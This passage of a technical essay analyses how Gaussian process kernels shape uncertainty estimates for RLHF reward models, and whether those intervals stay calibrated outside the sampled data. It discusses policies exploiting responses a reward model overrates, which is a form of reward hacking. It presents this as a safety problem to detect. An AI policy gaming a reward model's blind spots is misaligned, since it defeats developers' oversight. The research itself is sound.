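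With biased data, tuning these length-scales to fit the labels can fail for the feature on which the data are biased. Suppose all the responses in the comparison data have the same length. The length term is then zero for every pair of observed responses, so the length-scale for length has no effect on the probability of the labels. The tuning software will leave that length-scale at its starting value. But this arbitrary value determines the variance for a longer response that otherwise matches the data. If the response is one unit longer and the data determine the reward at the usual length exactly, the variance is 0.63 for a length-scale of 1 and 0.01 for a length-scale of 10.

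When preference data is selected by a visible feature such as response length, the variance rises for the missing responses only if the kernel distinguishes them from the sampled ones. The modeller can't learn the length-scale needed for this from the selected data, and has to either set it using other information or collect at least some responses of other lengths.

### Straight lines

The linear kernel,

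k(x, x′) = s₀² + Σᵢ sᵢ² xᵢ x′ᵢ,

assumes that reward is a weighted sum of the features, with a Gaussian prior of variance sᵢ² on each weight. The constant s₀² is an uncertain offset, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Under this kernel, an observation anywhere along a feature informs predictions everywhere along it.

For example, a linear kernel with one feature, no offset and a prior weight variance of 1 might be fitted to 100 scores at feature values of plus or minus 1, each with noise variance 1. The posterior variance of the weight is then 1/(1 + 100), or about 0.0099. At a feature value of 5, the variance of the reward is 25 times as large, about 0.25, so its standard deviation is about 0.50. A squared exponential kernel with unit variance and length-scale 1 gives a standard deviation of about 1.00 at the same point, the same as before any data.

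The absolute figures understate the contrast because the linear model's prior standard deviation at 5 is 5. The data have removed 99% of its prior variance there, but almost none of the squared exponential's. The difference in reward between this response and a reference response at 1 is a better quantity to watch. Its standard deviation is 0.40 under the linear kernel and 1.01 under the squared exponential.

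Suppose the average score is −1 at a feature value of −1 and 1 at a feature value of 1. These data fit a reward that continues along the same line, reaching 5 at a feature value of 5, just as well as one that levels off at 1.

| True reward at 5 | Linear kernel: mean 4.95, s.d. 0.50 | Squared exponential: mean 0.00, s.d. 1.00 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (the line continues) | too low by 0.1 s.d. | too low by 5 s.d. |
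| 1 (the reward levels off) | too high by 7.9 s.d. | too low by 1 s.d. |

Each kernel can be badly overconfident. The squared exponential kernel fails when the reward goes far beyond the range that its prior variance allows. But its error is safer for optimisation, because a policy will not learn to favour responses that the model scores too low. The linear kernel overestimates the reward, and the error grows with the feature. If a cautious developer subtracts two standard deviations from the mean before optimising, the linear kernel's score still rises by 0.79 for every unit of the feature, without limit.

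Another weakness of the linear kernel is that, even with many features, it has only a finite number of unknowns, one per weight. Rasmussen and Williams call such a kernel degenerate. The first section described a reward model head with about 512 parameters. With a linear kernel on 512 features, 512 independent, noise-free measurements of reward differences would reduce the variance of every reward difference to zero, including those that involve gibberish.

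### Sums and products

An additive kernel keeps the idea that each feature contributes separately, but lets each contribution be a curve:

k(x, x′) = Σᵢ kᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ).

Each kᵢ is a kernel on one feature. In *On Additive Gaussian Processes for Wind Farm Power Prediction* (2026), for example, every input has its own variance and length-scale. The posterior mean is then a sum of curves, one per feature, so a reward model developer could plot how much response length alone contributes to the predicted reward.

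A product kernel multiplies the parts instead:

k(x, x′) = Πᵢ kᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ).

The squared exponential kernel with separate length-scales is a product of kernels, one for each feature, because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Two responses must therefore be similar in every feature to have a high covariance. The kernel also lets the effect of one feature depend on the values of all the others.

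Consider responses to one prompt that are short or long and right or wrong. The data contain noise-free rewards for three combinations (short and wrong, short and right, long and right) but nothing for long wrong answers. Under an additive kernel, every possible reward function is a length effect plus a correctness effect. It follows that

f(long, wrong) = f(short, wrong) + f(long, right) − f(short, right).

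All three terms on the right are known, so the variance on the left is 0. Durrande, Ginsbourger and Roustant (2011), in *Additive Kernels for Gaussian Process Modeling*, proved this for three corners of a rectangle. Comparisons alone are enough to cause the problem. Moving one term across gives

f(long, wrong) − f(short, wrong) = f(long, right) − f(short, right),

so once annotators have determined how much length improves right answers, the model is certain how much it improves wrong ones.

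For the product kernel, let each reward have prior variance 1, and let r be the correlation between the two levels of each feature. The missing combination then has correlation r with each of the two observed combinations that differ from it in one feature. With short right answers, which differ in both, it has correlation r². Put these numbers into the formula for the posterior mean, and it becomes

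r · f(short, wrong) + r · f(long, right) − r² · f(short, right).

The covariance between this prediction and the missing reward is r² + r² − r⁴. Subtracting it from the prior variance of 1 leaves 1 − 2r² + r⁴ = (1 − r²)². The remaining variance is 0.56 for r = 0.5 and 0.04 for r = 0.9.

A modeller can also mix the two kernels. In the table, the total prior variance stays at 1 while the share given to the product term varies. The rest is split equally between length and correctness.

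| Share of prior variance in the product term | Variance of long wrong answers, r = 0.5 | Same, r = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (additive kernel) | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 100% (product kernel) | 0.56 | 0.04 |

The additive kernel's prediction is right only if the features do not interact, meaning that extra length changes the reward of a wrong answer by exactly as much as that of a right one. This seems doubtful, because extra length may add useful explanation to a right answer but more false statements to a wrong one. Suppose the observed rewards are 0 for short wrong answers, 1 for short right ones and 1.5 for long right ones, and that long wrong answers have a true reward of −0.5. The additive kernel predicts 0.5 with no uncertainty. The product kernel with r = 0.5 also predicts 0.5, but its standard deviation is 0.75, so the true reward is 1.3 standard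 deviations away. With r = 0.9 it predicts 0.54, and the true reward is 5.5 standard deviations away. In this example, the choice of kernel hardly changes the predicted reward and mostly affects whether the developer gets a warning.

The case for additive kernels gets stronger as the number of features grows. *Combining additivity and active subspaces for high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling* (2024) notes that product kernels can fall quickly to zero as two points move apart, while additive kernels do not. If two responses differ slightly in each of 20 features, with a correlation of 0.9 per feature, their overall correlation is 0.9 under an additive kernel with equal weights but 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 under a product kernel. Observing one response without noise leaves the other with a variance of 0.19 under the additive kernel and 0.99 under the product kernel.

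If each of the 20 features has two levels, there are about a million combinations. An additive model needs 21 well-chosen noise-free observations to determine the reward for every combination. Under a product kernel with low correlations, nearly every new combination would look unsupported, so high uncertainty would be useless as a warning.

The basic trade-off in choosing a kernel is how much to assume about which responses are similar. Stronger assumptions let scarce data inform predictions about more responses, but when those assumptions are wrong, the model's uncertainty is too low for responses the data doesn't cover.

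### Can the data choose the structure?

Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen (2011), in *Additive Gaussian Processes*, tried to let the data settle how far features interact. Their kernel has one term for each order of interaction. The term of order n sums the products of the one-feature kernels over every set of n features:

kₙ(x, x′) = σₙ² Σ k_{i₁}(x_{i₁}, x′_{i₁}) · … · k_{iₙ}(x_{iₙ}, x′_{iₙ}), with i₁ < … < iₙ.

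The full kernel is the sum of the terms of every order. The first-order term is an additive kernel, and the term of order D is a single product over all features. The number of products grows exponentially with D, but a recursive formula computes the sums in about D² steps. The method tunes the variances σₙ² to maximize the probability of the data.

The results varied widely between datasets, so no single structure is a safe default. First-order effects accounted for 71% of the variance on the concrete strength data, while the interaction of all eight inputs accounted for 99.5% on the pumadyn-8nh dataset. On the concrete data, the mixed kernel had a mean squared error of 0.089, against 0.157 for a squared exponential kernel. On a synthetic dataset, a model limited to first-order effects had an error of 1.259, while the mixed and squared exponential kernels both had an error of 0.045. But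 these errors come from ordinary train-test splits, where the test inputs resemble the training inputs, so they do not show which kernel gives reliable uncertainty estimates in a gap in the training data.

In one experiment, Duvenaud and colleagues did leave a gap in the training data. They generated data from the sum of two sine curves, one for each input, and trained a model with an additive kernel only on an L-shaped region. The model correctly predicted a peak far from the training data. They suggest that such models may suit problems where the inputs shift after training, and optimising a policy causes such a shift. But the true function in the experiment was additive by construction. If it had contained an interaction outside the L, the data would not have revealed it.

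The example with three combinations has the same problem. An additive function can fit any three rewards perfectly. Durrande and colleagues propose measuring the departure from additivity by the size of a noise term that captures whatever an additive function cannot fit. With only three combinations, the additive function leaves no residual, so this diagnostic would miss even a large interaction.

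The tuned variances can also mislead, because a large variance on a high-order term may describe mostly simple effects. A product kernel includes these effects as well as interaction. With r = 0.9, about 90% of its prior variance over the four combinations of length and correctness is a shared constant, 9.5% is their separate effects, and only 0.25% is their interaction. *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2022) uses a constraint that keeps the orders from overlapping, and could then set the high-order terms to zero on every dataset it considered.

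A developer who suspects an interaction can set the product term's share by judgement, as in the table above, and accept a higher variance on every untested combination, or can collect a few comparisons that include long wrong answers. Under the additive kernel, labelling the comparisons with the highest variance would never include these.

### Built-in invariances

Sometimes a modeller knows that a change to a response should not affect its reward. If g is such a change, the kernel can build in the invariance by summing over changed and unchanged versions of both responses:

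k_inv(x, x′) = k(x, x′) + k(g(x), x′) + k(x, g(x′)) + k(g(x), g(x′)).

This formula works when applying g twice restores the original response, as when g swaps British and American spelling. Every reward function under the new prior then gives both spellings the same reward. A simpler method is to convert all responses to one spelling and apply an ordinary kernel to the result. Rasmussen and Williams call this general technique warping and use it to build a kernel for periodic functions.

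If the kernel is invariant to a change in a response, the original and changed versions are equally familiar. The difference between their rewards has zero variance before any data arrive, so no labels can change it. This can protect against a known label bias. For example, if the kernel is invariant to removing compliments to the user, annotators who prefer flattering answers cannot teach the model to reward compliments, because an answer gets the same reward with or without one.

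If the invariance is wrong, it causes a different harm from a wrong additive kernel. The model gives both versions of a response the same reward, so optimisation pushes the policy neither towards the worse version nor away from it. If the policy drifts towards the worse version for another reason, the variance will not warn the developer.

### Kernels on text

Nobody has a complete list of the features that matter in a written answer. Most kernels for text therefore use an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies a squared exponential kernel with a single length-scale to prompt embeddings to predict how likely a model is to solve each prompt. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) models reward as a linear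 function of the embedding with Gaussian weights, which is equivalent to using a linear kernel.

Most of the assumptions about which responses are similar now come from the embedding. Suppose an embedding model gives an approved answer a cosine similarity of 0.95 with a copy that has the word "not" inserted, and 0.90 with a harmless paraphrase. If the embeddings have length 1, the squared distances are 0.1 and 0.2. After a noise-free observation of the approved answer, a squared exponential kernel with length-scale 1 gives the negated copy a variance of 0.10 and the paraphrase 0.18. Shortening the length-scale to 0.2 raises these to 0.92 and 0.99. At both length-scales, the dangerous negated copy counts as more familiar than the harmless paraphrase. Switching to a Matérn kernel would not change the order; only a different embedding, or different weights on its components, could. In neural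 reward models, training also shapes the embedding, which creates problems that a later section covers.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) provide the most direct evidence on what makes a good kernel for human values, in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. People rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten values, including morality, fairness and honesty. Other people rated the similarity of all 1,225 pairs of actions. A learning agent then used a table of similarities as its kernel. It learned from 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, then made 1,000 choices among the other 25 without further feedback.

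As a control, Wynn and colleagues built a kernel from the number of characters in each description and a reward equal to that number. The table shows results on the unseen actions. A bad choice is an action with a score below 50.

| Reward to learn | Human similarity: mean score | Human similarity: bad choices | Length similarity: mean score | Length similarity: bad choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
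| Morality | 71.3 | 18 | 51.6 | 438 |
| Fairness | 85.4 | 3 | 51.1 | 430 |
| Compassion | 57.5 | 410 | 39.6 | 562 |
| Number of characters | 48.3 | 476 | 44.3 | 531 |

The human similarities were far better for learning morality and fairness, but on compassion the agent still made 410 bad choices. The last row is odd, since the length kernel should suit the length reward. The length kernel did do better during the learning phase, with a mean score of 80.4 against 70.2, but the result reversed on unseen actions. Wynn and colleagues attribute the reversal to the particular split between the two sets of actions.

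They also built kernels from 20 language models and measured how well each model's similarities matched the human ones. For morality, the rank correlation between this match and the mean score on unseen actions was 0.63. It rose to 0.77 when they counted only similarities between seen and unseen actions, which correspond to c(a) in the formulas for the posterior mean and variance, and fell to 0.50 when they counted only those among seen actions. Gradually moving each model's similarities toward the human ones also improved its results, which makes it more likely that the similarities themselves caused the improvement.

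Using a poor kernel can be worse than using no kernel. Wynn and colleagues ran simulations that included a Gaussian process agent, and corrupted the similarities by varying amounts. When the corruption was large enough, the agent did worse than a standard method that learns about each action separately.

The study is only indirect evidence about the warning sign because it measured the scores of the chosen actions, not posterior variance. It also used direct ratings of brief descriptions rather than comparisons between full answers, and the agent in the experiments with human ratings used kernel regression, which predicts like a Gaussian process mean but has no variance. Still, the variance formula uses the same similarities, and the length kernel shows what could go wrong. The descriptions of two actions, "Pick up illegal items at the post office" and "Wear a scary costume to the costume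 party", differ in length by one character. A Gaussian process with the length kernel would treat them as near-duplicates, so after enough observations of the costume party, its uncertainty about the illegal items would be close to zero.

Human similarity judgements would avoid this mistake, but collecting them for 10,000 responses would mean rating about 50 million pairs. A developer would have to take the similarities from a language model instead, and among the 20 models in the study, the one that best matched human judgements had a rank correlation with them of only 0.40.

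## Are Gaussian process intervals calibrated outside the sampled region?

A Gaussian process gives a 95% interval for the reward of any response, including kinds of responses that no annotator has seen. If the true reward function is a random draw from the prior, these intervals have correct coverage on average, both near the data and far from it. For one fixed reward function, or with a wrong kernel, they can be badly miscalibrated outside the sampled region, and data from inside the region may not reveal this.

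### The guarantee

Imagine drawing a reward function from the prior, generating noisy scores from it, computing the posterior, and checking whether the 95% interval for some response a contains the true reward f(a). Whatever the scores turn out to be, the posterior puts 95% of its probability on the interval. Averaging over all possible scores therefore gives

P(f(a) is in the interval) = E[P(f(a) is in the interval | scores)] = E[0.95] = 0.95.

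*Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* calls this the average coverage theorem. Gustafson and Greenland (2009), in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, consider it a fundamental property of Bayesian intervals and are surprised that introductory texts rarely stress it. The theorem requires the prior to be the distribution that generates reward functions, so the kernel and its settings must be right. The noise model must also be right, and the data must be selected in a way that can be ignored when computing the posterior. With yes-or-no labels, the theorem applies to the exact posterior but not to Laplace's approximation, which understated the variance in the first section's example.

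The proof does not use the distance between a and the data, so the guarantee holds everywhere. But far from the data the posterior returns to the prior, and the interval is the prior mean plus or minus 1.96 prior standard deviations. The 95% figure there comes entirely from the prior the modeller assumed.

### One fixed reward function

A developer usually wants to know about one reward function, not an average over many. Suppose a reward has prior mean 0 and variance 1, and each score has noise variance 1. The table shows how often the 95% interval contains a fixed true reward when only the noise varies.

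| True reward | Coverage with one score | Coverage with no scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1 or −1 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 2 or −2 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 3 or −3 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Average over the prior | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Without scores, the interval always runs from −1.96 to 1.96, so it contains a given reward either every time or never. Both columns satisfy the guarantee, but if a response has no scores and a true reward of −3, its interval will be wrong every time and the model will overrate it by 3 points. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) draws the same distinction and adds that Bayesian intervals typically reach correct coverage for a fixed truth only in the limit of large data. That limit is never reached outside the sampled region, because no data are collected there.

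A wrong prior has a similar effect. Suppose the true rewards have variance 4 but the model assumes 1. Average coverage is then 67% for responses with no scores, 78% with one score, 92% with ten and 95% with 100. In 500,000 simulated studies by Gustafson and Greenland, a prior with half the true variance gave 92.1% coverage, and one with twice the true variance gave 96.5%. They call such deviations arguably modest, but each simulated study had data on the quantity being estimated, which could partly correct the prior, and a response outside the sampled region has no such data.

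Calibration can also be measured by fixing the reward function and averaging over responses. In *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, Pion and Vazquez (2025) measure the share of newly drawn inputs whose true values fall inside the intervals, when the new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. This has the advantage that held-out data can prove a model wrong, which a single observed value cannot do because a Gaussian posterior gives some probability to every range of values. On a standard test function with 150 training points, they found that the usual way of fitting the kernel gave accurate predictions but poorly calibrated uncertainty.

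Calibration in this sense holds for a particular distribution of inputs. *Scalable Logistic Gaussian Process Density Regression with Kinetic Langevin Sampling* (2026), which predicts the redshifts of galaxies, reports that its 90% intervals covered between 89.0% and 90.6% of the true values in every tenth of the brightness range. The test galaxies resembled the training galaxies, and the paper lists extrapolation beyond them as a limitation. Optimising a policy changes the distribution of responses, so good coverage on the reference policy's responses may not carry over to the responses that score highest after optimisation.

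### Fitting the kernel to the data

Modellers usually choose the length-scales, the prior variance and the noise variance by maximising the log marginal likelihood, which is the log probability of the observed scores after averaging over all reward functions in the prior:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term is higher when the observed scores vary together as the kernel predicts. The second penalises kernels flexible enough to fit many other patterns of scores, and the third is a constant. Capone, Hirche and Pleiss (2023) observe in *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* that this method often gives a good posterior mean but seldom a well-calibrated posterior. Alternatively, the modeller can use validation, fitting the model to part of the data and keeping the settings that best predict the rest. Pion and Vazquez report that experiments by Petit and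 colleagues found that the choice of kernel family often matters more than the choice between such criteria.

Neither method can determine how the kernel should behave outside the sampled region. The previous section showed this for data in which every response has the same length, and it remains true when lengths vary. Suppose annotators have judged only answers of up to 500 words, and the modeller adds an extra term to the kernel,

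k_new(a, b) = k(a, b) + τ² h(a) h(b),

where h is 0 for answers of up to 500 words and rises by 1 for every 100 words beyond that. For two answers in the data, h is 0, so the new term vanishes. The marginal likelihood and every prediction about a held-out answer from the same data are then the same for all values of τ.

For a 700-word answer, h is 2. Its covariances with the answers in the data are also unchanged, because the term added to each one includes a factor of 0. The posterior mean therefore stays the same, but the variance rises by 4τ². Setting τ to 1 instead of 0 adds 4 to the variance, and neither a million more scores for short answers nor yes-or-no comparisons between them could show which setting is right.

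A modeller might fit a squared exponential kernel with one length-scale and get a definite variance for the 700-word answer. The variance is definite because the modeller assumes that the same kernel and length-scale describe both short and long answers.

### Overconfidence inside the sampled region

A Gaussian process with the wrong kernel can be overconfident even between data points. In *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*, Rivera (2026) simulated random functions on a square, fitted a squared exponential kernel by maximum likelihood, and tested the 95% intervals at three points. In most simulations, the true function came from a Matérn kernel, so it was rougher than the model assumed. The table gives the range of coverage across the three points, with 100 observations on a regular grid.

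| Kernel that generated the function | Usual intervals | Corrected intervals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared exponential (model correct) | 0.94–0.95 | 0.99 |
| Matérn 5/2 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Matérn 3/2 | 0.82–0.86 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Matérn 1/2 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.88 |

The smooth kernel cannot represent rapid changes in the function, so the fitting procedure treats them as measurement noise. The model then predicts a function that is too smooth and understates its error. More data do not solve the problem. For the roughest functions, coverage was 0.62–0.75 with 36 observations and about the same with 100. Rivera also proves that, for mismatches of this kind, the extra error from the wrong kernel approaches a positive constant as the observations fill the region.

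The correction uses cross-validation to divide the squared error at each held-out point by the variance the model predicted there. It then averages this ratio over neighbouring points and multiplies the variance at a new point by the average. This helps considerably, although it makes the intervals too wide when the kernel was right. All three test points lay among the observations. Outside the sampled region, the correction would have to use ratios from points inside it.

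Theoretical results for the squared exponential kernel are even worse. In *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, Hadji and Szabó (2019) studied a slightly modified version of the kernel with its scale fitted by maximum marginal likelihood. They showed that for every "self-similar" function, whose fluctuations shrink at a steady power-law rate from coarse to fine scales, the probability that the 95% credible region contains the truth tends to zero as the data grow. The fitted length-scale is too long, and the region shrinks faster than the error. For analytic functions, which are much smoother, a region widened by a constant factor is reliable.

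Hadji and Szabó simulated 1,000 observations spread at random over an interval and fitted a Gaussian process with an ordinary squared exponential kernel, repeating the fit 100 times. The pointwise 95% intervals contained the true value in 97% of the fits at one location, 57% at another, and none at the function's highest point. With 500 yes-or-no labels instead, coverage was 85% and 89% at the first two locations and 12% at the highest point. The function has a sharp peak there, which a smooth model flattens, so the misses were probably underestimates. Widening the intervals by a factor of log n, or about seven, restored coverage in the regression simulation. Shortening the length-scale by a similar factor widened the intervals much less, but raised coverage at the peak only to 50%.

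Held-out data can expose many such failures. Graziani and Ngom (2025), in *Kernel Model Validation*, propose testing the whole set of held-out predictions at once with the Mahalanobis distance,

(f − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − m),

where f lists the held-out values, m lists their predicted means and C is their predicted covariance matrix. If the model is right, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are held-out values. They generated a function from a Matérn 3/2 kernel and held out 80 points:

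| Kernel in the model | Distance (about 80 expected) | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared exponential | 129 | 0.0004 |
| Matérn 5/2 | 85.8 | 0.31 |
| Matérn 3/2 (correct) | 80.7 | 0.46 |

Some errors may be larger than the model predicts and others smaller, and together they can still produce an ordinary distance. Graziani and Ngom therefore also convert the errors into 80 independent quantities that should each follow a standard normal distribution, and check the distribution as a whole. With preference data, nobody observes the true rewards, so a developer would have to test predicted choice probabilities instead.

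Passing the test supports a kernel only for responses like the held-out ones, as Graziani and Ngom acknowledge. In the example with the 500-word answers, all values of τ would give exactly the same p-value, so the test could not distinguish between them.

### Tests beyond the training range

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on extrapolation. It tests 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with 4 to 15 inputs and a measured number to predict, such as the strength of concrete. Nobody has run the same test on human preferences. Preference data would probably be harder, since the labels are choices and the inputs are embeddings with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

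Lawal and colleagues fitted and tuned every method on training data only, then tested it under three conditions. In the first, the test data were a random sample from the same range as the training data. Under mild shift, the test data were skewed towards one end of some variable but still overlapped with the training data. Under severe shift, five of the datasets had test data entirely beyond the training range, such as concrete older than any in the training set. The other two involved a new type of engine fault and a sensor's first winter. The table shows the average coverage of nominal 95% intervals for some of the methods.

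| Method | Same range | Mild shift | Severe shift | Width under severe shift (share of target's range) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Gaussian process, rescaled on held-out data | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Ensemble of five neural networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Quantile regression forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

The two Gaussian process methods had the highest coverage under severe shift among the 11 methods that always give an interval, but also the widest intervals. The rescaled version multiplies the model's standard deviation by a factor that gives correct coverage on held-out training data. Rescaling almost removed the effect of mild shift, but it raised coverage under severe shift by only five percentage points.

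The averages combine very different results from individual datasets, and those results depended heavily on the kernel. In one dataset, the models learned the heating needs of buildings with up to 25% glazing and predicted those of buildings with 40%. With the default squared exponential kernel, the intervals covered 8% of the true values. Using validation on the training data to choose between this kernel and two Matérn kernels raised coverage to 48%. In another dataset, about wear in ship turbines, the same procedure lowered coverage from 100% to 80%. The original intervals were twice as wide as the target's entire range, so they covered every true value but gave no useful information.

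Lawal and colleagues also checked whether gains from tuning carry over from validation data to test data. For the eight methods they tuned directly, they compared the improvements on the two datasets, using a score that penalises both wide intervals and misses. The rank correlation between the improvements was 0.33 in the same range, 0.40 under mild shift and 0.04 under severe shift. These correlations pool very different methods, so they do not measure Gaussian processes alone, but they agree with what the extra kernel term implies and with the opposite effects of kernel choice on buildings and ships.

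Coverage also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but in a reward model underestimates would be safer, since optimisation favours the responses that the model overrates. In one run on the glazing data, the Gaussian process underestimated the average heating load of buildings with 40% glazing, predicting 21.9 against an observed 25.4, because its mean was returning to the prior.

The sensor data show a different failure. At most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the training range on any one input, but coverage for the two Gaussian process methods was only 0.71–0.72. The relation between the readings and the true carbon monoxide level had changed, and posterior variance would not be expected to rise when the inputs resemble the training inputs. A reward model would have the same problem if a confident tone deserved a high reward on the training prompts but a low one on new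 prompts, and the features did not distinguish the two sets of prompts.

Another option is to abstain by returning an infinite interval. One of the 12 methods does this when the held-out training data resemble the test data too little, and otherwise adjusts its intervals by how similar the two are. On the five datasets with true extrapolation, it abstained on 98% of the test points. Abstention is therefore a usable warning, but an incomplete one. On the concrete dataset, the method gave finite intervals for 3% of the points, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

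### Correct ranking and correct width

A developer who wants to send the riskiest 5% of responses to human reviewers needs the uncertainty to be larger where errors tend to be larger. If the developer instead rejects every response with a standard deviation above 0.5, the standard deviation must also match the typical size of the errors.

A model can have either property without the other. Halving all the standard deviations of a perfectly calibrated model leaves the ranking unchanged, so the reviewers receive the same responses, but coverage of the 95% intervals falls to 67%, and the rule now rejects only responses whose correct standard deviation is above 1. If a model instead gives every response an interval of the same width, a developer can choose the width so that average coverage is exactly 95%, but the intervals don't help identify which responses are risky.

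The ensemble of neural networks in Lawal and colleagues' study came close to the first case. Under severe shift, the median rank correlation between the width of its intervals and the size of its errors was 0.65, but its coverage was only 0.60. Its members' predictions differed more where the errors were larger, but not by enough to make the intervals as wide as they needed to be. Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because errors are partly random. If the error for one response has twice the standard deviation of the error for another, and both errors are Gaussian and independent, the first is larger only 70% of the time.

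A wrong kernel can change how answers rank by uncertainty, as well as the overall scale of the uncertainty. If only the scale were wrong, a few labels could correct it. In the example with the 500-word limit, suppose that when τ is 0, the 700-word answer has variance 0.5 and a short answer in a language missing from the data has variance 1. When τ is 1, the 700-word answer has variance 4.5 and becomes the riskier of the two. No rescaling can reverse this, and both kernels fit the existing data equally well.

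Lawal and colleagues recommend reporting results for several kernels, instead of a single tuned one, where they expect extrapolation. For a reward model, this would at least identify the responses whose ranking depends on the kernel, but deciding which kernel is right requires labels from the new region. Early versions of Graziani and Ngom's optimisation algorithm approached the target and then circled it, because the values measured at new points were implausible under the Gaussian process. One run took 136 iterations to converge. Graziani and Ngom changed the algorithm to test each new batch of measurements against the model's predictions, and to add a term to the kernel after repeated failures. It then converged in 18 iterations. The equivalent for a reward model would be to collect comparisons on the policy's own responses during optimisation, and to repeat this as the policy changes,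 since each check covers only the kind of response it sampled.

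## Do Gaussian process uncertainties find the errors of reward models?

A developer can test the uncertainty directly by sorting a reward model's predictions from most to least certain and checking whether accuracy falls as certainty does. An indirect test uses the uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label next, and checks whether the model learns faster than it would from random comparisons. Researchers have run both tests, first on robots and later on language models, and the results were mostly favourable. But the training data in these tests had no deliberate bias. On the one benchmark built to amplify a bias, the uncertainty was least useful where the reward model did worst.

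### Robots with a handful of features

Bıyık and colleagues began this line of work in 2020 with robots whose movements they could describe with a few numbers. A simulated robot that tosses an object had two features, the length of the throw and the number of flips. A simulated car had four, and a swimming robot had ten. With so few features and at most 200 comparisons, they could compute a squared exponential kernel exactly and needed an approximation only for the yes-or-no labels. They asked the question with the highest expected information gain, the score Houlsby and colleagues used to choose comparisons.

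They also had ten people teach a real robot a version of mini-golf, with the speed and angle of the shot as features. Each person privately gave eight targets different scores, then answered 15 questions chosen by information gain, 15 chosen at random, 15 chosen for a linear reward model, and five random test questions.

| Reward model and questions | Accuracy on test questions | Rating of the robot's best shot (1–9) |
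| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian process, informative questions | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Linear model, informative questions | 0.62 | 3.4 |

The two Gaussian process models differ only in the questions asked, so the gain between them comes from using the uncertainty to choose questions. The gain is statistically significant, but the sample is small. Ten people answered five test questions each, and the gap in accuracy amounts to six of those 50 answers. The linear model failed for a different reason, because a linear reward is always highest at the edge of the range and so cannot favour a target in the middle.

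In the simulations, the benefit of informative questions depended on the test set. Most random movements are dull, such as a car edging back and forth, so Bıyık and colleagues tested on movements spread over the feature space. They note that a much larger test set would consist mostly of dull movements, on which random questions could look as good or better. The spread-out test is the relevant one for overoptimisation, because optimisation leads to unusual responses.

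Exact kernels need much more time and memory as comparisons accumulate. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel processed about 850 comparisons in ten hours on a problem with two inputs. With ten inputs, it ran out of memory after 650. A table of covariances for that many comparisons takes only about 14 megabytes, so the software probably caused the memory failure. Running time is a more basic obstacle because it grows with the cube of the number of comparisons, and language model developers often have tens of thousands.

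### Building a Gaussian process from a language model

The cheapest construction for a language model is the Bayesian linear head from the first section. Let z(a) be the embedding of response a together with its prompt. The reward is a weighted sum, r(a) = θᵀz(a), and each weight in θ has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. Write dᵢ for the difference between the embeddings of the two responses in comparison i, and wᵢ for the weight p(1 − p) from the first section. Laplace's approximation then gives the weights a Gaussian posterior with covariance H⁻¹, where

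H = λI + Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ dᵢᵀ,

and the standard deviation of the reward is

u(a) = √(z(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ z(a)).

As the first section noted, such a head is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel, here k(a, b) = z(a)ᵀz(b)/λ. To see that the two descriptions give the same posterior variance, stack the differences dᵢ as the rows of a matrix D, put the weights wᵢ on the diagonal of W, and apply the standard formula for the inverse of such a sum:

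zᵀH⁻¹z = zᵀz/λ − (Dz/λ)ᵀ (DDᵀ/λ + W⁻¹)⁻¹ (Dz/λ).

The term zᵀz/λ is the prior variance. Dz/λ lists the covariances between the new reward and the reward differences in the comparisons, and DDᵀ/λ holds the covariances among those differences. The result is the variance formula from the first section, applied to reward differences. H has a practical advantage because it has one row per feature, however many comparisons there are.

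Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and 100 comparisons, each with weight 0.25, between responses that differ by one unit in the first feature only. Then H is diagonal with entries 26 and 1. The reward difference for a one-unit change in the first feature has variance 1/26, or about 0.04. For the same change in the second feature, which never varied within a comparison, the variance is still 1.

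A linear head can only reweight features that the network already computes. A developer can also place a Gaussian distribution on weights inside the network, usually those of a low-rank adapter, a pair of small trainable matrices added to a frozen layer. The reward is no longer linear in these weights, but near the fitted weights θ* it is approximately linear:

r(a; θ) ≈ r(a; θ*) + g(a)ᵀ(θ − θ*),

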